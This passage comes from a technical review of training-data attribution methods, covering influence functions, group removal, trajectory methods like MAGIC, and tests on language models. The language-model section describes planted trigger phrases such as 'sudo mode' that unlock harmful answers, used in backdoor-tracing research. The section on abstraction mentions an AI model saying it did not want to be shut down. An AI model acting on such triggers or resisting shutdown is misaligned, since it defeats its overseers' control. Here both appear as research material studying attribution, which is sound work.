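The selection already uses exact individual effects, so more accurate scores would not prevent the failures for pairs and clusters. One-pass selection on these effects is guaranteed to work when all cross-leverages are zero.

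The positive result for adaptive selection covers only pairs. In the same family of regressions, suppose each of the two points has a positive effect and the two cancel. If the most influential point belongs to the best pair, adaptive selection finds that pair, because it removes this point first and the new scores then rank every possible partner correctly. The condition on the most influential point is necessary. It fails for A, B and E, and in the construction with copies, where adaptive selection starts with the wrong cluster and cannot correct the mistake.

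The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection does not apply either, because it requires submodularity. Hu and colleagues examine an approximation that includes interactions between pairs of points. If the residuals are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the probability that this approximation is submodular for n points is at most (1/2)^⌊n/2⌋, which is less than one in a thousand for 20 points. They infer that the actual effects are unlikely to be submodular.

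### How much adaptive selection helps on real data

The theorems show that one-pass selection can fail, but they don't show how often it does. Hu and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of selection on real data, with 50 test points for each data set:

| Data | Model | Training data | Largest set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (strength of concrete mixes) | Linear regression | 980 mixes | 100 |
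| Waveform (two classes of signal) | Logistic regression | About 3,200 signals | 100 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small neural network | 5,000 images | 50 |

The one-pass method used exact individual effects for Concrete and influence scores for the other two data sets. Adaptive selection had the larger average effect on all three, and it had the larger effect on more test points than the one-pass method did. The benefit therefore extends beyond constructed examples, but the comparison doesn't show how far either method falls short of the best possible set.

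On artificial data with two opposing clusters of 50 points, the methods performed about equally well until the set grew larger than one cluster. Adaptive selection then performed clearly better, as expected if cancellation caused the difference.

Adaptive selection also took a lot of computation on the neural network. Hu and colleagues averaged over five training runs. They removed five images at a time instead of one and started each retraining from the previous parameters, but the evaluation still took about 28 hours for a network that a modern graphics processor can train quickly.

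### Evidence that sums rank groups well

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, provide the best evidence for adding up scores. They trained logistic regressions on five data sets, including hospital records, emails and images. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups of 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training points. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose members resembled one another or all had a strong influence on the same test point. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

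The summed influence of a group's examples often differed greatly from the actual effect of removing the group, but it ranked the groups well. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, whether the target was a test prediction, the loss on a test point or the loss on the removed points. The sums usually had the right sign. They also usually underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

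The pattern also appeared in naturally occurring groups. In a data set of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

Leverage helps to explain why the sums can still rank groups correctly. A group that is a representative share α of a large data set accounts for about a share α of the curvature in every direction, so its actual effect is about 1/(1 − α) times the sum of its examples' individual effects. For a quarter of the data this factor is 1.33. The sum is therefore too small, but groups of equal size stay in the right order. The order changes when some groups account for much more of the curvature in a particular direction than others do.

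Koh and colleagues analyse this with the one-step Newton approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. It was much more accurate than summed influence on most of their data. For c copies of a point in a two-class model, it gives the same factor of 1/(1 − ch), with the leverage h weighted by the second derivative of the loss. They also construct cases in which the summed influence and the Newton estimate have opposite signs, or in which the factor varies so much between groups that summed influence no longer ranks them reliably. They could not explain why the results on real data were so much better than the theory guarantees, and left open whether the same holds for neural networks.

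Part of the high correlation may come from the range of group sizes. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. Ranking groups of equal size is harder. A high correlation over many groups also doesn't ensure that a search will find the most influential one, because the search favors extreme groups, which may have unusually high leverage.

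### Correcting the parameter shift

Summing influences relies on two linear approximations, one of how far the parameters move and one of how much the target changes as a result. Researchers have proposed a second-order correction for each.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the parameter shift. They multiply the weight of each example in the group by 1 + ε and adjust the weights of the others so that the total stays the same. Setting ε = −1 removes the group. They then write the shift as a series,

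εθ₁ + ε²θ₂ + …,

and keep two terms instead of one. For a single example among n, the ε² term is of order 1/n², which is usually negligible. For a group containing a share p of the data, it is of order p².

If the third derivatives of the loss are small, the extra term is

θ₂ = p/(1 − p) × (I − H⁻¹H_S) θ₁,

where H is the average Hessian over all the training data and H_S is the average over the group. When the group has the same average curvature as the whole data set, H⁻¹H_S equals I and the correction vanishes. The term θ₁ already contains the factor 1/(1 − p), so it gives the right answer for a representative group.

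The two copies of (2, 10) are not representative, because they make up half the data and account for 80 per cent of the curvature. For these points the estimates are:

| Estimate of the change in slope when both copies go | Value |
|---|---|
| Summed influence | −0.8 |
| Sum of exact individual effects | −1.33 |
| First term of the rebalanced series | −1.6 |
| First two terms of the rebalanced series | −2.56 |
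| Actual change | −4 |

The second-order correction improves the estimate, but two terms are too few when a group has this much leverage. Basu and colleagues report that, in a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 55 per cent when they removed half the training data. In deep neural networks, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates were good.

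### Correcting the change in the target

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order parameter shift and correct the estimate of how the target responds to it. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z) over the examples z in the group, so that u/n is the estimated shift in the parameters. Their estimate of the removal effect is

(1/n) ∇fᵀu + (1/(2n²)) uᵀH_f u,

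where H_f is the Hessian of the target function f. The added term contains a contribution from every pair of examples. If the target curves upwards in every direction, as a loss does around its minimum, a pair contributes a positive amount when both examples push the parameters in similar directions, and a negative amount when they push in opposite directions.

Heo and colleagues prove that in logistic regression with two classes, whether two similar examples are redundant or complementary depends on their labels. Similar examples with the same label are redundant, so adding both reduces the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. Similar examples with different labels are complementary, because together they locate the boundary between the classes.

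The correction does not account for leverage. If the target is the slope of the line through the four points, H_f is zero and the estimate stays at −0.8. If the target is instead half the squared error on a test point at (1, 4), which the line fits perfectly, the target's gradient is zero, and so is every influence score. Removing both copies of (2, 10) raises this target to 8. The corrected estimate is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, which is better than zero but far too small, because it still uses the first-order parameter shift.

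Heo and colleagues tested their estimate by retraining six combinations of data and model:

- logistic regression on MNIST;
- small neural networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), Concrete and Parkinsons (measurements of patients' speech);
- ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

For each combination they removed 50 groups, one at a time, and measured the change in the average test loss. Each group contained 400 examples (100 for Concrete) for which the model gave similar outputs. Summed influence ranked the groups well in some cases on MNIST, but its correlation with retraining was close to zero in the hardest cases. The corrected estimate had the highest correlation in all six comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.67. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results, and adding it to the new correction either made little difference or made the estimate much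 worse. TRAK and TracIn, with their scores summed over each group, did about as well as summed influence.

The groups in each comparison were the same size and had similar members, which may explain why summed influence did much worse than in Koh and colleagues' experiments. The choice of target probably matters too. When a model fits test data about as well as training data, the gradient of the average test loss is close to zero at the trained parameters, so the first-order term is small and the curvature term matters more. In an extreme case described by Hu and colleagues, the target is the training loss itself and every influence score is zero. A test on individual predictions, whose gradients need not be small, might show a smaller gain.

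### Choosing data for Llama-3.1-8B

Interactions also matter when influence scores are used to choose training data, because the examples with the highest scores tend to resemble one another. Heo and colleagues turned their estimate into an adaptive search that adds examples one at a time and penalizes those that resemble the examples already chosen. From about 270,000 instructions with answers, they selected 13,534 for each of seven tasks and used them to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives test scores out of 100, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the best result among three other methods, which choose examples whose gradients or internal representations resemble those of the task:

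| Task | Random choice | Summed influence | With interaction term | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
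| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 | 61.8 |

Selection by summed influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks. With the interaction term, it beat random choice on all seven tasks and every other method on five. The additional search took less than a minute per task because both versions use the same gradients.

This experiment is good evidence that ignoring redundancy can ruin a selection. It is weaker evidence that the interaction term measures removal effects correctly, because it tested the final models and not the predicted effect of removing any group. None of the rival methods penalized similar examples, so a simpler rule for keeping the selection varied might have achieved some of the same gain.

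### Does the linear datamodeling score favour additive methods?

The LDS relies on sums of attribution scores, so Hu and colleagues ask whether a high LDS indicates a better attribution method or only one that fits the assumption that effects add up, which they reject. They still consider the score informative, but want measures that account for interactions between training examples.

A method that predicts the effect of every single removal exactly can get a lower LDS than one that gets some of them wrong. Suppose a model's output is 1 if its training data include p or its duplicate q, and a third example, r, adds 0.1. Removing only p or only q changes nothing, so the exact removal effects of p, q and r are 0, 0 and 0.1. Over all eight possible training subsets, the sums of these effects have a rank correlation of 0.57 with the outputs. The weights that fit the outputs best are 0.5, 0.5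 and 0.1. They are wrong about the effects of removing p and q, but their sums have a rank correlation of 0.81 with the outputs.

In its defence, the LDS compares predictions with the outputs of models that were actually retrained. Strong interactions between examples lower the score of every method that relies on sums, so the LDS partly reflects the problem. Ilyas and colleagues also found that sums of fitted weights predicted the outputs of networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 very well. If the goal is to predict the effect of such random changes, it is right to reward the best-fitting weights.

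However, random subsets rarely reveal amplification. If a data set contains ten copies of an example, a random half of the data will omit all ten only about one time in a thousand. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still badly underestimate the effect of removing all ten copies, which may be the set that a search for influential examples should find.

The summing step is also easy to replace. Heo and colleagues computed the same kind of rank correlation using one estimate for each whole group. They did not call it LDS because their estimates are not sums, but their test shows that the same measure can be used to compare additive and non-additive methods.

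### What would settle the question

Existing experiments differ in too many ways to show when the summed effects of single examples predict a group's effect well enough. Koh and colleagues used groups of very different sizes and simple models, while Heo and colleagues used similar examples and average test loss. A decisive experiment would hold the group size and the target fixed, and compare removing random groups, clusters of similar examples, and sets chosen by a search. If sums predicted all three effects about equally well, additivity would be a safe working assumption for that model. If they worked only for random groups, users could still trust them for random changes to the data, but not for finding influential subsets.

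The experiment should measure errors in the size of the effect as well as in the ranking. If the sum is five times too small for every group, the rank correlation is still perfect, but researchers who use the sum to search for a flipping set will remove too many examples or conclude that no such set exists. For neural networks, they would also have to retrain several times without each group to separate its effect from random variation between training runs.

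In linear regression, we can check a group without retraining, because the largest eigenvalue of its table M limits how much the summed scores can underestimate any part of the parameter shift. If the eigenvalue is 0.1, they underestimate it by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. For the two copies of (2, 10), the eigenvalue is 0.8, which gives the factor of five. Exact search can find the most influential set for a single coefficient, so researchers could use it to measure how often greedy selection misses that set across many real data sets. In the seven microcredit trials, one-pass selection did nearly as well as exact search, which suggests that the failures Hu and colleagues prove possible are not inevitable in practice.

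## Whether influence estimates predict retraining in neural networks

In linear regression, a single example's influence score is wrong only because it ignores the example's leverage, and one division corrects the error. Neural networks have no such exact correction. Koh and Liang's evidence that the scores predict retraining in neural networks came from a network with 2,616 parameters, and later researchers had trouble reproducing the result on larger networks.

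### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested influence estimates on networks that classified iris flowers from a few measurements and were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For one network, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Using LiSSA instead of the exact Hessian made little difference, so most of the error came from the first-order approximation.

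They then tested image classifiers. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest scores and retrained without each one, starting from the trained parameters. These are the rank correlations for networks with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
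|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from a single test image, so the table is only a rough guide. In a separate test of the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Weight decay didn't always raise the correlation. VGG13 and ResNet18 had higher correlations without it on the CIFAR-10 image with the highest loss.

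On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a network of 25.5 million parameters, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15. But these retraining results may have been as unreliable as the estimates.

### Noise in the retraining itself

As a check, Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network for two more passes through the data without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Removing one of the 1.2 million photographs could easily have a smaller effect than these changes. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues consider the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examine the procedures used to validate the scores.

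Retraining from scratch adds further variation, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs.

A better attribution method cannot reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose removing an example changes the average loss on a test input by 0.01, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring that change with a standard error of 0.005 would take 800 runs with the example and 800 without. The difference between a single pair of runs would be almost entirely noise, so even perfect attribution scores would correlate poorly with it.

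Researchers can remove larger groups of training examples, average over many runs, or start both runs from the same parameters and use the same data order. These tests measure different effects, so a method can predict one well and another badly.

### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided retraining by using tasks where they thought they knew which training examples should matter. They fine-tuned two chatbots with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. There were three tasks:

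- They mixed harmful examples into harmless ones, then tried to trace harmful answers to the harmful examples.
- They fine-tuned on texts in several classes, such as emotions or types of arithmetic problem, and tried to trace each test text to its own class.
- They planted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that unlock harmful answers, and tried to trace an answer to examples with the same trigger.

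The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind. The gradient methods are LiSSA, DataInf (an approximation that takes less compute) and a plain inner product of gradients. RepSim instead compares the model's internal representations of the two texts.

| Task | Llama 2, gradient methods | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, gradient methods | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
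| Harmful examples, 50% of data | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of data | 0–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |
| Emotions | 27–33% | 89% | 36–44% | 92% |
| Grammatical changes | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
| One trigger | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

When 8 per cent of the data were harmful, the gradient methods did no better on Llama 2 than choosing examples at random. RepSim's advantage was smaller further down the ranking. On Mistral, only 16 per cent of RepSim's top examples were harmful, compared with about 11 per cent for the gradient methods.

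Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that damping outweighs the curvature. The Hessian of a large model is close to zero in most directions, so they argue that the inverse of H + λI is nearly I/λ, and multiplying by it changes little. This fits their finding that LiSSA performed almost the same as the plain inner product. But the argument fails in the few directions where the loss curves sharply. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the correct multiplier is 0.099, while I/λ gives 10. Gradients tend to concentrate in those directions. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that keeping a small share of the directions on GPT-2 gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them.

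Their second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, while RepSim's stayed high.

The third is that parameter changes don't reflect behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.2 percentage points with the harmless data and by 91 with the harmful data. This shows that distance is a poor guide to behaviour, but not that influence scores are. An influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the target's gradient, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length, and two shifts of the same length can have opposite effects.

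These results count against using influence scores to find harmful training data, but they don't directly test the effect of removing examples. With twenty harmful examples in the data, removing any one of them might change nothing. The tasks also favour RepSim, since texts of the same kind tend to have similar representations. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selections worked better for emotions and grammar. However, this measures how well the selected examples train a model by themselves, not the effect of removing them.

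### What damped scores estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than retraining. They break the gap between the two into five parts:

1. *Warm start.* The formula describes a small move from the trained parameters, but retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
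2. *Proximity.* Damping penalizes any departure from the trained parameters.
3. *Non-convergence.* If the developers stopped early, retraining also shows what more training would have done.
4. *Linearization.* The formula replaces a curve with its tangent.
5. *Solver error.* Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse.

Only the last two are errors in the calculation. The first three arise because the formula describes a different change to the model, which they define as the *proximal Bregman response*. Write θˢ for the trained parameters, converged or not. The response to removing z is the move from θˢ to the θ that minimizes

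average of Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first and third terms penalize changes to the outputs and the parameters, and the second raises the loss on z. Dᵢ is the *Bregman divergence* between the new and old outputs on example i. It is the loss at the new output minus the linear approximation of that loss around the old output. If the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two outputs.

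The distinction matters, for example, when a model is fitted to the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 but training stops at θ = 3, before it reaches the mean of 4. Retraining to convergence without the 10 gives 2, a change of −1. This change combines a rise of 1 from finishing the training with a fall of 2 from removing the 10. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response is −2.33 and the influence score is −1.75, both closer to the −2 from removal alone than to the −1 from retraining.

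Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence scores with all three results. The figures are rank correlations for the loss on MNIST test images:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
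| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, chance often produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so the scores showed no detectable relationship with retraining from scratch. All five parts of the gap were small in logistic regression, while non-convergence was the largest part in a small transformer language model. Unlike those of Basu, Pope and Feizi, the experiments showed no strong link between the errors and depth, and widening a network reduced the linearization error.

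This explains why researchers can compute the scores accurately and still fail to predict retraining. Bae and colleagues say the response is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. But a student contesting a grade wants to know what a classifier trained without a particular essay would have done, and for these networks she can't learn that from the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, likewise describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice.

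### Following the training run

*Trajectory methods* drop the assumption that training reached a minimum. Instead they follow an example's effect through the updates that produced the model. In the simplest kind of training, each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. Leaving out example z at step t therefore shifts the parameters by η∇L(z, θₜ). Each later step multiplies this shift by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at that step, because the shifted parameters have slightly different gradients. At the end of training, the target has changed by about

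η ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ).

Suppose there is one parameter with constant curvature h, and z pulls on it equally at every step. After T steps, the total effect is the pull times (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h. As T grows, this multiplier approaches 1/h, the one in the influence function. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a curvature of 0.5 gives the full multiplier of 2, but a curvature of 0.001 gives about 95 instead of 1,000, because the run is too short to move far in such a flat direction. The limited length of the run thus acts as damping, with no λ to choose. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that influence functions also arise as a limit of this kind of calculation without assuming convexity.

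The methods differ in how much of the run they keep:

| Method | What it stores | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Inner products of training and target gradients at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and curvature estimates for a few segments of the run | The formula above, treating each segment as uniform |
| MAGIC | A few saved states at a time, recomputing the rest | The exact derivative through every step |

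TracIn omits the factors I − ηH, which amounts to assuming that later training does not alter earlier shifts. SOURCE keeps these factors but assumes that the statistics of gradients and curvature are stable within each segment of training, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. SOURCE can therefore account for changes in the learning rate and for when an example appeared. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) lists both among the advantages of following the training run.

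MAGIC first fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that training gives the same model every time. It then works backwards:

1. Compute the target's gradient at the final state, which includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters.
2. Reload the previous state and its batch, and record how much each example in the batch affected the target through that step.
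3. Carry the gradient back to the previous state, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's contributions.

Saving every training state would take enormous storage. MAGIC saves a number of states that grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, and recomputes the others when it needs them. In practice this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test image on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC has to repeat the backward pass for each new target, while the other two need little extra computation. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one backward pass is still enough to estimate how removing any set of training examples would affect that target.

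MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change to an example's weight doesn't make the derivative jump. Standard training often isn't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training first was enough to fix this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### Accuracy in fine-tuning and pretraining

Summed influence scores already rank removals well in logistic regression, so the trajectory methods matter most for neural networks. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where such methods go wrong, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. Their results appear below with Ilyas and Engstrom's. All the figures are rank correlations with retraining in which the researchers kept the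 rest of the original run the same:

| Training | Model | Removed | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier from scratch | ResNet-9 | Random 1% of images | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Random 1% of examples | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | One example from one step | AdamW-influence | 0.28–0.67 |
| Continued pretraining | GPT-2 | One example from one step | AdamW-influence | 0.73–0.84 |
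| Pretraining, whole run | 86 million parameters | Random subsets | MAGIC, stabilized | 0.17–0.22 |
| Pretraining, 100 steps | 152 million parameters | Random subsets | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |

On ResNet-9, existing methods reached only 0.25, and on Gemma they did no better than guessing. The comparison favours MAGIC because the retrained models repeated the course of the original run, which TRAK and EK-FAC don't use. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of training data removed grew towards 20 per cent, as expected of a first-order estimate.

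Deng and colleagues found two main sources of error. Many trajectory methods assume the simple update described above, but most developers use AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Removing an example also changes those averages, which affects later steps. Their corrected method, AdamW-influence, accounts for this change. On Llama 3.2, it raised the correlation from 0.16–0.33 to the range in the table.

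Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, which got worse with higher learning rates and longer runs. On both Llama 3.2 and GPT-2, AdamW-influence was least accurate at the highest learning rate. Lowering the rate would make attribution easier, but the model may then learn too little. However, a formula can estimate the error for each example without retraining. In tests on small image networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error.

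Pretraining makes the problem of length much worse. Lee and colleagues trained their models on equal parts of web text and arithmetic. In the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step of the backward pass. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 per cent multiplies it by about 10⁵³. A standard 32-bit number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸, so 45 per cent of the scores were not finite. Capping the derivative prevented the overflow but did not make the scores accurate, though they tested the capped scores on only 12 subsets for each of two runs, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

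The method worked well in short windows, while a plain inner product of gradients had a correlation near zero. The method failed in a 400-step window, but the batches were also smaller, so the window's length may not be the only cause.

The rankings were specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations between runs were only −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns for whole categories were stable; worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. A block's score may therefore predict the effect of removing it in the original run but be almost useless for predicting that effect in a new run.

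### Covariances and distributions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use sampling instead of inverting the Hessian. They draw many sets of parameters around the trained ones, with low-loss sets more likely, and record each training example's loss and the target for every set. The estimated effect of removing an example is the covariance between its loss and the target. If the target tends to be high when the example's loss is high, then removing the example, which lets its loss rise, should raise the target.

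For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the samples of θ have a mean of 4 and a variance of ¼. Near 4, the loss on the 10 falls by 6 for each unit that θ rises, so its covariance with θ is −6 × ¼ = −1.5, which equals the influence score. The covariance and the influence score agree whenever the loss is quadratic and the target is linear in θ. In a neural network they can differ, because the samples also reflect the shape of the loss further from the trained parameters, including in directions where the Hessian has no inverse.

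Kreer and colleagues report state-of-the-art results at predicting retraining. In their conference slides, they list the limits as models of about 3 billion parameters, 50 million tokens and uncertainty about how to choose the sampling settings. Sampling also introduces error, so if an example's loss is only weakly related to the target, it takes many samples to distinguish the covariance from zero.

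Mlodozeniec and colleagues want an attribution method to predict how removing a training example would change the whole distribution of outputs across random training runs. Suppose every run gives a loan applicant a score of 0.5, but without a certain training example, half the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so a method that predicts only averages would find no effect. But if approval requires a score of at least 0.7, removing the example raises the applicant's chance of approval from zero to one half. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report finding real training examples that greatly change the distribution without necessarily changing its mean.

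### An experiment to decide between the replies

These replies to the critics are hard to compare because each uses a different standard of accuracy. One could test them together on a model small enough to retrain many times, such as GPT-2 during fine-tuning. The test would use 50 equal-sized groups of training examples and retrain the model without each group, using the original random seed and 19 others. With 20 more runs on the full data, that makes 1,020 runs, about two and a half times as many as Quirke and colleagues used to compare EK-FAC with TrackStar. Splitting the seeds in half and correlating the average effects of removing each group across the two halves would show how well any method could do given the noise.

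Researchers would first solve for the proximal Bregman response to each removal, without using influence scores, and check whether it predicts the average effect of retraining. If it does, better solvers should make ordinary influence scores useful for predicting retraining. Otherwise, Bae and colleagues have explained what the scores measure, but improving the calculation will not make them predict what a new model would do.

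The second would compare MAGIC's scores from the original run with the average effect over the other seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the scores over several runs to predict this effect. But if scores from any two runs correlate at only 0.05, which is within the range Lee and colleagues found, each average would need about 170 runs for two such averages to correlate at 0.9. Averaging would then require nearly as much retraining as measuring the effects directly. Removing groups may give more stable results than scoring single blocks, and the experiment would show by how much.

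The same runs would also test the Bayesian scores against the average effects and show whether some removals change the spread of the outputs more than their mean. If many do, even a method that predicts the average perfectly would miss part of the training data's effect on the outputs.

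## Whether top-ranked training examples taught the behaviour

Suppose a language model outputs "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." A training text can state this fact without having taught it to the model. If a thousand other texts also state it, removing one would change little. A text can also contribute without stating the fact, as a news report datelined "Warsaw, Poland" might. Influence scores are meant to find texts that changed the model, so checking whether the top-ranked texts state the fact is only an indirect test of the scores.

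### Abstraction, sparsity and word order

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied language models of up to 52 billion parameters, mainly by reading the passages that ranked highest. These passages became more abstract as the models grew. For example, when an AI assistant said that it did not want to be shut down, the top passages for the smallest model mostly shared short strings of words with the answer, while those for the largest model shared themes such as the wish to survive. A small share of passages had much higher influence scores than the rest, but the total influence was spread over too many passages for the outputs to look like copies of a few memorized texts.

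They also found that when a prompt named an office and the model completed it with the holder's name, passages that mentioned the office before the name had high scores, but passages that gave the same information in the opposite order had scores close to zero.

Grosse and colleagues did not retrain these models to test whether the passages mattered. Their early keyword filter favoured passages with matching words, and their later searches covered only part of the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues read the results as evidence that surface features affect the scores more than meaning does, although they also cite the paper as showing greater abstraction in larger models.

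### Keyword search and the source of a fact

Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, compared it with BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact, although it uses no information about the model. Akyurek and colleagues (2022) had earlier fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know, and found that BM25 traced these facts to their source better than TracIn or a comparison of internal representations.

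Chang and colleagues argue that whether a passage states a fact is a separate question from whether it influences the model. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar did better than BM25 on this measure, called the *tail-patch score*.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, got the opposite result with a similar score that counts changes in either direction. They used a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts and averaged the results over 25 sentences it had generated. One training step on the ten texts that BM25 ranked highest changed a sentence's probability by 57 per cent. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9 per cent and ten random texts by 8.8 per cent, but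 they ran TrackStar without the part of its curvature correction that depends on the query. The top ten from their own method, which briefly trains the model on the sentence and finds the training texts whose loss changes most, changed it by 78 per cent.

A more basic weakness of the tail-patch score is that it measures what a text can teach the finished model, not what the text taught it during training. A near copy of the sentence would score well even if it had never been in the training data, and keyword search is good at finding near copies. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained a model on literary texts after removing up to 100 top-ranked passages. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the loss on the generated sentences more than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar, but they tested only four sentences.

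Some answers may not come from any training document that states them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, a document supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. For reasoning questions, such as simple arithmetic, the top documents hardly ever contained the answer. Many instead showed how to solve that kind of problem, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to different questions of the same kind. This would be expected if the models had learned a method, but Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data and did not retrain the models without these documents.

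### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they knew which sentences had mattered:

1. Choose a property, such as the use of "himself", and find every training sentence that has it.
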